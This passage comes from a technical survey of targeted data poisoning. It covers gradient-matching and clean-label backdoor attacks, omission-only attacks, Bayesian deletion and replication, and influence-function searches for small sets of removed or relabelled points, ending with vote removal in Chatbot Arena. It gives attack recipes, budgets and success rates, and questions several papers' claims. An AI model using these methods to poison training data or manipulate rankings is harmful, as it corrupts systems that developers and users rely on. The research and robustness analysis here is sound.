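where F is the network, and following it would teach the network the wrong answer. A checker would notice that image, so the attacker makes other images produce a gradient in the same direction. It selects P training images that really belong to the class y_adv and adds a change Δᵢ to each. No pixel value may move by more than ε on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker chooses the changes to minimize

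B(Δ) = 1 − cos(g, Σ ∇L(F(xᵢ + Δᵢ, θ), yᵢ))

B is 0 when the altered images' combined gradient points the same way as g, and 1 when the two are at right angles. Alignment is enough because when the victim takes a small gradient descent step of size α using its own gradient h, the loss on the target with the wrong label changes by about −α(h·g). As long as h·g is positive, each step brings the network closer to the wrong answer, although the target never appears in training.

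The attacker calculates the changes on a single trained network with its parameters held fixed. Starting from random changes, the attacker improves them over 250 steps while keeping every pixel within the bound, repeats this eight times, and keeps the best result. The victim's network starts from different parameters, so the gradients are not guaranteed to stay aligned. In the example that Geiping and colleagues tracked, they stayed aligned throughout training, whereas training on clean data eventually pushed the network in the opposite direction.

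Gradient matching considers the parameters of all layers, so it works better than feature collision when the victim trains every layer. Geiping and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 by changing pixel values in 1% of the training images by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale and training an 18-layer network from scratch. Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, *MetaPoison* 42.5% and the feature-collision objective 1.25%. The rates are averages over ten targets, with eight victim models each.

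Many developers randomly shift, crop and mirror images during training to reduce overfitting. This cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5% when the attacker hadn't planned for it, but applying the same random changes while crafting the poisoned images raised the rate to 91.25%. Success also depends on which network the victim trains. At a bound of 8, images crafted with one kind of network succeeded 45% of the time on that kind but only 8% on another, VGG11. Crafting the images with six networks of three kinds raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35%.

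The attack also worked on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Altering 0.05% of them by at most 8 made a newly trained network misclassify the target 80% of the time, and crafting the images took less than four hours on a graphics processor. The attack was less effective against Google's Cloud AutoML, whose models the attacker couldn't inspect. With 0.1% of the images altered by up to 32, the wrong label was among the model's top five predictions in all five runs but came first in only one.

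These percentages make the attack look smaller than it is, because all the altered images come from one class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 0.05% of its images is about half of an average class, and 0.1% is nearly all of one. On CIFAR-10, 1% of the images is 500, or a tenth of a class.

### Reruns in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have repeated these attacks and found that gradient matching still works well on CIFAR-10. *SAGE* ran 20 trials with 500 altered images for each bound. Gradient matching succeeded in 75% of trials at a bound of 8, 95% at 16 and 100% at 22. Feature collision succeeded only 15% to 35% of the time, even when the victim retrained just the last layer. Shafahi and colleagues reported a perfect success rate, but on an easier task with two classes and far fewer images.

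An average success rate can hide large differences between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching on 100 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10, trying to make models misclassify each image as each of the other classes. With a 1% poisoning budget, the average success rate was 78.94%. The attack succeeded in all eight trials in 58.67% of cases, but less than 40% of the time in 17.44% of cases.

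They suspected that images which a clean model finds easy to classify are hard to poison. To measure this they trained 100 clean networks for 40 epochs, or passes through the data, and recorded how often each image got the right label along the way. Among aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 images with the highest scores and 93.83% on the 50 with the lowest. The gap widened as the budget shrank. For dogs, the easiest class to classify wrongly after cats, the results were:

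| Share of images altered | Dogs with the highest scores | Dogs with the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.5% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

Results on the low-scoring images somewhat overstate the attack's effect, because clean networks often misclassify those images anyway. In about an eighth of the pairs of image and wrong class that Xu and colleagues examined, the clean model already predicted the class the attacker wanted. The score also separates extremes better than it ranks ordinary images. Among 200 aeroplane images chosen at random, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, and on a harder dataset with 200 classes it didn't predict success consistently. Still, an attacker who needs one specific prediction can't choose an easier target, so the average success rate over random targets may be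 a poor guide to that attacker's chances.

Clean-label backdoors succeed more often than attacks on single images, helped by a trigger on the test input. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) reran two of them, LC and SIG, on CIFAR-10 and reported success rates of 99.92% and 98.08%, with about 94.7% accuracy on clean images. Each attack altered 5% of the training set, or half of the target class. Four newer attacks tested in *SAGE* altered a tenth of the target class and succeeded about 90% to 94% of the time when the victim had no defence.

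### Overwriting a sample or uploading a new one

Researchers often describe the same attack as both addition and modification. Geiping and colleagues describe poisoned images as "inserted into a dataset", but their equations alter images already in it. The summary of *SAGE* describes attackers injecting examples, while its formal model has them replacing existing ones. In *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022), the section on label flipping includes an attack that sends new junk emails full of harmless words to a spam filter. That attack is an addition because it doesn't change any existing labels.

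An attacker modifies a sample when the altered version replaces one that the victim would have trained on without the attack. For example, if an attacker perturbs a photograph of a frog and the perturbed version replaces the original in the training set, the attacker has modified a sample. If the victim trains on both versions, or never had the original, the attacker has added one. By this test, a paid worker who gives an image the wrong label on first seeing it has flipped a label, even though no correct label was ever stored. Similarly, a partner in a joint project who perturbs its own images before handing them over has modified them without a break-in.

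Uploading a perturbed image requires less access than overwriting a stored one. An attacker who uploads an image needs only a place where the victim collects data and a labeller who will give the image its obvious label. Gradient matching suits this well, since it requires a trained network and the images to be perturbed, but not the rest of the training set. An attacker who overwrites a stored image needs write access or control of the address the victim downloads it from. A success rate measured by overwriting images therefore doesn't directly show what an outsider could achieve by uploading them.

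The budget changes as well. Uploading 500 perturbed frogs uses a budget of 500 in Add_b, and overwriting 500 uses the same budget in Rep_b. But overwriting includes 500 omissions, which remove clean frogs that would otherwise have worked against the attack. If a class has n images and the attacker overwrites a share r of them, an uploader who wants perturbed images to make up the same share must add

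a = rn / (1 − r)

| Attack | Images in the class | Overwritten | Uploads for the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 500 | 556 |
| LC or SIG, CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Gradient matching, ImageNet (0.05%) | about 1,280 | about 640 | about 1,280 |

When the poisoned share of a class is small, an attacker who uploads images needs about as many as one who alters existing images, but at half the class the uploader needs twice as many. To match an attacker who overwrites nearly the whole class, as in the ImageNet tests at 0.1%, the uploader would need an impractical number. This assumes that the attack's success depends on the perturbed share of the class. If it depends more on the number of perturbed images, as it did for backdoors in language models, uploading would lose less of its effect.

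The two versions also leave different traces. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* ranks attacks by how much information about the clean data a very simple detector would need to detect them. The original number of samples is enough if the attack changes that number, but if it changes how common some feature is, the detector needs the frequency of each feature.

The attack introduced in that paper avoids both checks by editing records in pairs. For example, one portrait might show a person smiling without a hat, and another a person wearing a hat but not smiling. The attacker edits the first to show both a smile and a hat, and the second to show neither. The numbers of portraits, smiles and hats stay the same, but smiles and hats now occur together more often, and an image generator trained on enough of these edited pairs learns the link. Detecting the change would require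 knowing how often every pair of features occurred together in the clean data. An attacker who can only add portraits can also strengthen the link, but each addition makes the dataset larger.

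## An attack that only omits samples

An attacker who only omits samples chooses which ones to leave out, without changing any images or labels. *Learner-Independent Targeted Data Omission Attacks*, presented at a workshop in New York in February 2020, introduced the idea for white-box attackers and tasks with two classes. Barash, Farchi, Kraus and Shehory developed it into Targeted Data Omission in 2021, adding black-box attacks and testing neural networks, SVMs and decision trees.

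The attacker starts with a training set S and a test input t, and looks for a set O of samples to omit such that:

- O contains at most k samples from S;
- a model trained on S \ O, the samples that remain, gives t a wrong label;
- that model is about as accurate on other inputs as one trained on all of S.

This is an instance-targeted attack in the class Rem_k, and the attacker never alters t itself. Barash and colleagues capped k at the square root of the number of training samples. With 400 samples, the attacker can omit up to 20. There are about 2.8 × 10³³ ways to choose 20 samples out of 400, so the attacker needs a method that avoids trying them all.

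### Three ways to choose the samples

With two classes, the target t has one correct label, y, and one wrong label, y*. The quickest method omits the k training samples labelled y that are closest to t. This leaves a gap around t, so the label the learner gives t depends on the samples surrounding the gap. If most of them are labelled y*, t is likely to get that label too. The attacker doesn't have to train any models, but does need a sensible measure of distance. For images, it makes more sense to compare features from a trained network than raw pixels, because pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two photographs show similar things.

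The greedy method uses the learner itself to find out which samples matter:

1. For each sample still in the set, the attacker trains a model without that sample and records how strongly the model favours y* for t.
2. The attacker permanently omits the sample whose absence helped most.
3. The attacker repeats both steps on the smaller set until the model mislabels t or the budget runs out.

The first round takes n trainings for n samples, the second n − 1, and so on. An attacker who uses the whole budget trains

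n + (n − 1) + … + (n − k + 1) = kn − k(k − 1)/2

models. For 400 samples and k = 20, that is 7,810. The table shows how the number grows when k is the square root of n, rounded down.

| Training samples | Budget k | Share of the data | Greedy retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 5% | 7,810 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 2% | 123,775 |
| 50,000 | 223 | 0.45% | 11,125,247 |

If each training run took one second, the runs in the first row would take a little over two hours and those in the last about 129 days. The last row is for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, on which training a network takes much longer than a second.

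The greedy method can also miss samples that affect the label only when omitted together. The toy spam filter described earlier copies the label of the message with the closest link count. Suppose the test message has six links, two ordinary messages have five each, and the nearest spam message has eight. Omitting either five-link message changes nothing because the other is still closest, so the attacker has no reason to choose either in the first round. The nearest-neighbour method omits both and succeeds. This is less of a problem with learners that output probabilities, since a single omission may shift the probability even if it doesn't change the label.

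The third method is a genetic algorithm. The attacker starts with many candidate sets, each containing at most k samples to omit, and gives each set a fitness score. The attacker then combines parts of the best sets, two at a time, to make new candidates, occasionally swapping one sample for another at random. The attacker scores the new candidates and repeats the process. Because the attacker scores whole sets, the search can keep a useful pair of samples that the greedy method would overlook.

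A candidate's fitness should be high when omitting its samples makes the model favour y* for t, so the fitness function printed in the 2021 paper must be read as training on the remaining set, S \ O. A model trained on O would have learned from at most k samples, and the attacker could learn nothing from it about the victim's model. Scoring each candidate requires training one model, so 50 candidates over 50 generations would require training 2,500. The attacker can fix that number in advance whatever the size of the dataset, but the search may not find a set that works.

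### Why a good learner can be fooled

Barash and colleagues also proved that omission succeeds with high probability against any successful learner in a simplified version of agnostic PAC learning. "Agnostic" means that the data need not follow any rule exactly, and the learner only has to come close to the best rule available. The result depends on the dataset's size and distribution. In particular, enough data of the class the attacker wants must already lie near the target.

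The reason for this condition is that omitting samples can make one distribution look like another. Suppose a small region around t contains samples of both classes, and the attacker omits all those with t's correct label. The remaining data looks like an honest sample from a different distribution, in which everything in that region belongs to y*. A learner that succeeds on every distribution must predict y* for t on that one, so it also predicts y* under the attack, where it receives the same data.

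Suppose the region holds 2% of the remaining distribution and the learner's error is within 0.5 percentage points of the best possible. The learner must then label at least three quarters of the region y*. But if the region had contained no y* samples to begin with, the omission would have emptied it. The learner could then put any label there without affecting its error, so its guarantee would not determine how it labels t.

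The budget, however, limits how many correctly labelled samples the region can contain. The attacker must be able to remove them, and k is capped at the square root of n, so they can make up at most 5% of a set of 400, or 1% of a set of 10,000. The argument therefore works best for targets that lie where the classes mix, or that already sit among samples of the wrong class. An ordinary photograph of an aeroplane, with thousands of similar photographs around it, is a much harder target. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding on altered images, described earlier, that their attacks worked best on images that clean networks classified inconsistently.

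The learner must also be able to label the region differently from its surroundings. A model limited to a straight boundary can't assign y* to only a small region in the middle of the other class. It may keep labelling t correctly because any line that put t on the wrong side would misclassify many other samples.

### Results when the attacker knows the learner

In the white-box experiments, omission succeeded at a rate of 0.80 on IMDB, a collection of film reviews that the learner classifies as positive or negative. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it succeeded every time against a neural network. On synthetic data, the rate ranged from 0.58 to 0.99. Barash and colleagues summarize white-box success as above 80%, which overstates the results at the lower end of that range. They describe the changes in overall accuracy as negligible, as expected when the attacker omits so few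 samples.

These rates are high partly because a white-box attacker can test an attack before carrying it out. The greedy and genetic methods train the victim's own learner on each candidate set and check whether the target changes label. If training involves no randomness, the victim will get exactly the model the attacker got, so success depends mostly on whether a suitable set of samples exists and whether the search finds it. The test is less reliable for a network that starts from random parameters, since the victim's training run may differ from the attacker's.

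### The black-box comparison

The attack was much weaker when the attacker did not know the exact learner. Barash and colleagues report black-box success rates of 0.14, 0.15 and 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and compare them with an average of 0.085 for attacks in a public benchmark. They conclude that omission does systematically better than these attacks.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced that benchmark because researchers had tested their attacks in settings too different to compare the results. The team first reproduced the original experiments and then changed one thing at a time. For feature collision, the attack that produced the poisoned frogs, the success rate changed as follows.

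| Change to the original set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Random crops and flips in training, with a more common optimizer | 51% |
| Features from a network trained on CIFAR-100 | 16% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 on the 0–255 scale | 7% |
| Target image mirrored after the attacker has planned the attack | 7% |
| Victim uses ResNet-18, a more widely used network | 4% |

They also found that the poisoned share of the data is a poor measure of an attack's budget. With 1% of the data poisoned, the convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% on 500 training images to 26% on 50,000, while a clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%.

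The benchmark therefore tests every attack under the same conditions. In its main transfer-learning test, the victim takes a network trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, and trains a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. Of these, 25 are poisons, whose pixel values differ from the originals by at most 8. The attacker has the parameters of one ResNet-18 network. For the black-box score, the victims use two other designs, VGG11 and MobileNetV2, and the benchmark averages the results. An attack succeeds only if the victim assigns the target one class specified in advance. Each score comes from 100 trials, with the same randomly chosen targets for every attack.

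The online leaderboard kept by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues gives higher black-box rates than the paper for four of the five attacks.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | White-box, paper | Black-box, paper | Black-box, leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 16.0% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| Convex polytope | 24.0% | 4.5% | 7.0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85.0% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 3.0% | 3.5% | 6.5% |
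| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 2.0% | 4.0% | 9.5% |

The 0.085 (8.5%) matches the result for bullseye polytope, averaged over the two victim networks, not the average of the five attacks, which is 4.8% in the paper and 7.7% on the leaderboard. Using the higher figure, if anything, makes the comparison less favourable to omission, though the other differences mostly favour it.

The first is the budget. The square-root cap allows 50 omissions from 2,500 images, twice the benchmark's 25 poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues also ran their attacks with 50 poisons, and in the black-box test feature collision reached 7.0% and convex polytope 8.0%. Crafting the poisons with several network designs at once raised these rates to 19.5% and 22.0%. Two of the three omission rates are lower than both of those rates, and the third is only slightly higher. With 250 poisons crafted this way, feature collision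 reached 69%.

The feature extractor matters at least as much. The benchmark's rates were measured on its own networks, trained on CIFAR-100, so they aren't comparable to rates measured with other features. Changing only the extractor lowered feature collision's rate from 92% to 16%, a far larger gap than that between omission and the benchmark. The leaderboard lists no omission attack, and its format hardly allows for one, because entrants submit batches of poisoned images.

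Success is also defined differently: Barash and colleagues aim to get the target misclassified, whereas the benchmark requires a particular wrong class. Xu and colleagues, who test attacks from the same benchmark, note that its criterion is strictly stronger. The difference is large when the clean model makes many mistakes. In the benchmark's setting, clean models were about 75% to 80% accurate, so they misclassified a fifth to a quarter of test images without any attack. If any wrong label counted, a success rate of 0.14 to 0.25 on random targets would be evidence of an effect only if the clean model had classified those targets correctly. A clean model would give a random target one particular wrong class only about 2.5% of the time, which is its error rate divided by the nine wrong classes.

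The benchmark also restricts its attackers to clean labels and tiny changes, which rules out the much easier attack of adding the target itself with the wrong label. So the black-box results suggest that omission sometimes works on CIFAR-10 when the attacker doesn't know the learner, but they don't establish that it works better than adding or modifying the same number of samples.

### Simplicity, learner independence and sanitization

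*Learner-Independent Targeted Data Omission Attacks* presents omission as much simpler to implement and analyse than attacks that mix several operations. That is fair for the nearest-neighbour method, which takes a few lines of code. Barash and colleagues add that their black-box attack needs far less computing than the benchmark's attacks. That could easily be true of a method that trains no models, but not of the greedy method. A greedy search on CIFAR-10 would take millions of retrainings, whereas Geiping and colleagues crafted their poisons for the much larger ImageNet in less than four hours.

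Getting into a position to omit the right samples is harder. Unlike gradient matching, all three methods require access to the whole training set, and the chosen samples may come from anywhere in it. An outsider who controls one website can withhold only the images on that site. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 Google Images results for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Even if the owner of such a site withdrew every image, those images would not necessarily be the target's nearest neighbours. An insider with access to the stored dataset does not face this obstacle.

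The claim of learner independence is stronger in the 2020 paper, where the attack is said to succeed "regardless of the target learner". The nearest-neighbour method chooses the same samples whichever learner the victim uses, but whether omitting them has any effect depends on the learner. In an SVM, only the support vectors, which are the training samples close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it, determine the boundary. Omitting any other sample leaves the trained SVM unchanged. If the target is well inside its own class, its nearest neighbours may include no support vectors, and the attacker could use the whole budget without moving the boundary. The same omission would have a very different effect on a learner that copies the nearest sample's label.

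The theorem doesn't remove this difficulty, because it applies only to learners that meet its standard and targets that meet its condition. In the experiments, rates fell from 0.58 or more in the white-box setting to 0.25 or less in the black-box setting. The drop partly reflects a change of dataset, but it also suggests that samples chosen for one learner are often the wrong ones for another. The attack would be better described as "applicable to many learners" than as "independent of the learner".

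An attack that only omits samples at first seems immune to sanitization, in which the victim searches the dataset for suspicious samples and deletes them. Every sample left after the omission is genuine, so there is nothing to find. Deleting more samples can't restore the missing ones either, and might make matters worse. For example, suppose a filter deletes any sample whose label disagrees with its neighbours' labels. Once the attacker has omitted most of the correctly labelled samples around the target, the few that remain are in the minority, and the filter may mistake them for errors and delete them too.

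But Barash and colleagues note that a defender who knows the size of the dataset can expose the attack, because even one missing sample makes the count wrong. Omission therefore escapes defences that inspect only the samples present, but not those that compare the dataset with a record of what it should contain. A count is the simplest such record, though it doesn't show which samples are missing or whether anyone removed them on purpose. It is also of little use for data scraped from the web, where pages disappear all the time and nobody knows the right number.

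### Replications and later attacks

No independent replication of Targeted Data Omission appears to exist. Its results are also hard to compare with other work, since later studies of targeted poisoning have mostly used perturbed images. Xu and colleagues, for example, define their attacker as replacing part of the clean data, which includes omission, but they never test omission alone.

One experiment comes close to measuring what omission contributes to a replacement attack. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) compares two attackers who try to lower overall accuracy on MNIST, one by adding corrupted samples and the other by replacing clean samples with them. Replacement was only slightly more effective, but the attacker chose the clean samples to replace at random. The paper suggests that an ideal attacker would remove the most important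 ones, but leaves this to future work and notes that it is less likely to be possible without direct access to the victim's systems. The small difference therefore shows the value of omitting samples at random, whereas the attacks of Barash and colleagues depend on choosing them carefully.

A later attack makes that choice in a different field, Bayesian statistics. There, the analyst starts with a prior belief about an unknown quantity θ and updates it with data. The result, called the posterior, is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, consider an attacker who wants to pull the posterior towards a distribution of its own choosing, using only genuine observations. The attacker gives each observation Xᵢ a whole-number weight wᵢ. A weight of 0 omits the observation,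 1 leaves it alone and 2 or more repeats it, so that

posterior ∝ prior(θ) × Π p(Xᵢ | θ)^wᵢ

The weights may differ from 1 by a total of at most B, and none may exceed a limit L. The attacker can only omit samples if L is 1, but can also add copies of samples if L is higher.

The attacker minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the posterior is from the distribution the attacker wants. For each observation, the slope of this measure is

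average of log p(Xᵢ | θ) under the current posterior − its average under the desired one

If the slope is positive, the observation fits the analyst's current belief better than the belief the attacker wants to instil, so omitting it helps the attacker. If the slope is negative, the attacker gains by repeating the observation. One batch of random draws from each of the two distributions is enough to estimate every slope, whereas the greedy method of Barash and colleagues trains a separate model for every sample in every round.

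The simplest version calculates the slopes once and, when only omission is allowed, removes the B observations with the largest positive slopes. Carreau and colleagues improved on it much further with methods that recalculate the slopes as the weights change. One method changes a single weight by one at each step. Another first allows fractional weights and then rounds them to whole numbers. Allowing fractions makes the problem convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The attacks could distort one chosen conclusion while barely changing the others. Carreau and colleagues assume that the attacker knows both the data and the statistical model, and that the analyst suspects nothing.

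Allowing copies also lets the attacker keep the number of samples unchanged, so counting them doesn't reveal the attack. Suppose an analyst estimates an average from ten measurements with the values 1 to 10, starting with no preference among the possible answers. Without an attack, the estimate is 5.5. An attacker who can make two changes could omit the measurements 1 and 2, which raises the estimate to 6.5 but leaves only eight measurements. Omitting 1 and repeating 10 raises it to 6.4 and leaves ten. The analyst would have to look for duplicates to notice the change, and in many datasets identical measurements are not unusual.

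## How many points must be removed or relabelled to change one outcome

An attacker can choose which samples to omit by retraining the model for every candidate set, as in the greedy version of Targeted Data Omission, but this soon takes too much computing time. Influence functions require less computation because they use a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing or relabelling one sample. Researchers have used them to count how many changes it takes to reverse one prediction, research finding or ranking, mostly without an attacker in mind.

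### Estimating a deletion without retraining

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted this old statistical technique to modern machine learning. Suppose training picks the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss over n samples,

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

where zᵢ is the pair (xᵢ, yᵢ). If one sample z gets a little extra weight ε, the minimum moves, and it starts to move at the rate

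dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of that sample's loss. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The sample z can move the parameters a long way in directions where the loss is flat, but it has little effect where the loss curves sharply, because the other samples hold the parameters in place.

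Every sample starts with a weight of 1/n, so deleting z changes its weight by ε = −1/n and moves the parameters by about (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂). Relabelling moves that weight from z to a copy z' with the other label, which changes the parameters by about −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇L(z', θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)]. The dot product of either result with the gradient of a test prediction estimates the change in that prediction.

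The formula is exact only for tiny changes in a training point's weight, and deleting a point is a larger change. Koh and Liang therefore tested the formula on handwritten digits using logistic regression, a simple classifier. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one test image, deleted each in turn and retrained. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. The theory assumes a convex loss, which has a single minimum, so it doesn't strictly apply to neural networks, but Koh and Liang found the estimates useful there too.

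A training image's closeness to the test image was also a poor guide to its influence. When the model had to tell 1s from 7s, many training images of a 7 made it less likely to recognize a particular 7, so an attacker who deleted them would have made the correct answer more likely.

### Searching for a set that flips a prediction

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, wanted to give people a way to contest automatic decisions. If a student's essay got a poor grade only because of a few training essays, the student could argue that those essays were irrelevant or wrongly graded. Their search for such a set has three steps:

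1. Estimate how much the deletion of each training point would change the predicted probability for the test point.
2. Sort the training points by this estimate, with the most useful deletions first.
3. Go down the list, adding up the estimates, until the total carries the prediction across the classification threshold. If the list runs out first, the search has failed.

A refined version then updates the parameters as if those points were gone, recalculates the estimates and searches for a smaller set among them. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which takes 2.3 passes on average. In one case, the model had labelled a favourable film review as negative, and removing a single training example, a hostile review that also mentioned sex and drugs, would have reversed the label.

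In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) used the one-pass search with the estimate for relabelling instead of deletion. With word counts as features, the search took 19 milliseconds per film review on a laptop. Both papers used two-class logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters.

Yang, Xu and Yu compared removing points with relabelling them, using training data without added noise. The table gives the average number of points in the sets each search returned, with the share of the training data in brackets.

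| Dataset | Training points | Removed, one pass | Removed, refined search | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 21,120 | 965.4 | 440.4 (2.1%) | 67.0 (0.3%) |
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 712.8 | 636.8 (9.2%) | 138.5 (2.0%) |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 768.6 | 411.6 (4.3%) | 49.3 (0.5%) |

The refined removal search needed 4.6 to 8.3 times as many points as relabelling. The removal averages are also well above the square-root budget of Targeted Data Omission, which would allow 145, 83 and 98 deletions on these three datasets. For many test points, though, Yang, Jain and Wallace report that deleting a few tens of examples would have been enough, including for some predictions that the model had made with high confidence.

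The film-review row is the least certain. Yang, Jain and Wallace had earlier reported an average of 151 removals for film reviews with word counts as features. By that figure, relabelling has almost no advantage over removal. It is unclear why the later number is four times as high, especially since the two papers' figures for hate speech are close (415 and 411.6).

### How often the flip was real

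A set of training points estimated to flip a prediction may not do so when the model is retrained, and both teams tested this. The table covers the four datasets that both teams used, with word counts as features and, for removal, the refined search. All percentages are shares of the test points.

| Dataset | Removal: set found | Removal: flip confirmed | Relabelling: set found | Relabelling: flip confirmed |
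|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 78% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
| Essays | 12% | 11% | 77% | 40% |
| Hate speech | 67% | 60% | 99% | 87% |
| Tweets | 99% | 91% | 100% | 75% |

Yang, Xu and Yu's results don't support the claim in their abstract that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points "can always flip a prediction". Across their datasets and both kinds of features, the search found a set of training points to relabel for 61% to 100% of test points, and retraining confirmed the flip for only 39% to 87%. They later write "usually", which is fairer but still too strong for the essay and loan datasets, where retraining confirmed a flip for fewer than half of the test points. Some sets for film reviews must also have been larger than 2% of the data, since the average was 2.0%.

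Relabelling reversed far more predictions than removal on essays and hate speech, but removal reversed more on film reviews and tweets. For those last two datasets, the relabelling search nearly always returned a set, but about a quarter of the sets failed to flip the prediction. This is probably because the search stops as soon as the estimated total crosses the threshold, so even a slight overestimate leaves the set a little too small. An attacker could relabel a few more points and retrain until the prediction flipped, so the averages for relabelling are probably somewhat low, though hardly by enough to close a gap of six or eight times.

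There is also a bias in the other direction, because Yang, Jain and Wallace averaged only over test points for which the search found a set. If the later comparison did the same, it left out the predictions that were hardest to change by removing points, which were common on hate speech.

### Why relabelling goes further

For logistic regression, a short calculation explains most of the gap. The model gives a sample x the probability

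p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

of having label 1. The gradient of its loss on a sample with label y, which is 0 or 1, is (p − y)x. A sample labelled 1 therefore contributes −(1 − p)x to the summed gradient. At the trained parameters, the contributions of all the samples balance out to zero, together with that of the penalty on large parameters. Any change to the data upsets the balance, and the size of the upset determines how far the parameters move.

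| Change to a sample labelled 1 | Contribution afterwards | Shift in the summed gradient | Shift if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | 0 | (1 − p)x | 0.1x |
| Keep it and add a copy labelled 0 | −(1 − p)x + px | px | 0.9x |
| Relabel it as 0 | px | x | x |

Relabelling a sample is the same as removing it and adding a copy with the opposite label, so its shift is the sum of the shifts from those two changes. To a first approximation, the parameters move by −(1/n) H⁻¹ times the shift, so all three changes push the model in the same direction and differ only in strength. Relabelling has twice the effect of removal when p is 0.5, ten times the effect when p is 0.9, and a hundred times the effect when p is 0.99.

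Deleting a sample that the model already fits well achieves little, because the model had almost stopped learning from it. An attacker who can only delete should choose samples that the model fits badly, but these are scarce in clean data. Relabelling doesn't have this limitation, because it gives a well-fitted sample a large error, and training then adjusts the model to reduce it. At p = 0.9, adding a mislabelled copy has 90% of the effect of relabelling, so most of the effect of relabelling comes from adding the wrong label rather than removing the correct one.

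The calculation also predicts that the gap should narrow when the model is less sure of its training labels. Yang, Xu and Yu ran a test that allows a check. They flipped 30% of the training labels at the start and looked for sets that would correct the model's mistakes. The average sets, adding up noisy and normal points, were:

| Dataset | Removed, refined search | Relabelled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
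| Loan defaults | 72.6 | 34.5 | 2.1 |
| Film reviews | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Hate speech | 125.2 | 64.0 | 2.0 |

With that much noise, a well-calibrated model would seldom be more than about 70% sure of any label. The formula then gives a ratio of 3.3 for a sample whose recorded label has a probability of 0.7, and 1.4 for one at 0.3. A ratio near 2 fits this range, but the agreement is only rough because the two searches don't pick the same samples. The removal search favours samples with a large 1 − p, so the ratio of the counts should be smaller than the ratio for a typical sample.

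### Economic findings that depend on a few people

Yang, Jain and Wallace learned during peer review that economists had already faced nearly the same problem. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) asked in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* how much a study's conclusion could change if someone dropped the worst possible small share of its data. They were concerned with imperfect samples rather than attackers. Survey teams fail to find some people, others refuse to answer, and the population that a policy later affects always differs a little from the one in the study.

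Broderick and colleagues' question concerns the attacker class this report calls Rem_b, with b set to a small fraction of the sample. An exact answer would again require trying every possible set of observations, so they give each observation a weight, calculate how fast the result changes with each weight, and drop the observations whose removal should change the result most in the chosen direction. They then rerun the analysis without those observations. If the conclusion changes, they have proved the study fragile, even if the estimates were rough.

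In a randomized study of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme, in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the sample was enough to reverse the sign of some estimated health effects. In a Mexican study of microcredit, or small loans to poor households, removing one of 16,500 observations reversed the sign of the average effect on household profit. Removing 15 households produced a statistically significant effect with the opposite sign to the original estimate. Other findings tested in the same way held after the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data.

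A large sample doesn't protect against this. The standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty, shrinks as the sample grows, but the share of the data that someone must drop to change the result depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise in individual observations. For example, suppose a study averages a million measurements that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 0.02. The standard error is 0.001, so the average is 20 standard errors above zero and seems certain to be positive. But dropping the largest 1% of the measurements lowers the average by about 0.027, which makes it negative. Dropping 1% of a billion such measurements would have the same effect. This can happen without wild outliers or a wrong statistical model, since the example has neither.

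Broderick and colleagues advise readers to be more cautious about applying such findings to other populations, but don't recommend discarding them. An attacker who can omit data could use the same numbers to see how many points they would have to remove to change each finding.

### Two votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. Companies use its rankings to choose and promote models. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the method of Broderick and colleagues to 57,477 published votes from the site, most of them on models that are now old. Removing two votes (0.003%) changed which model ranked first.

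The ranking comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use for sports. Each chatbot i has a score θᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

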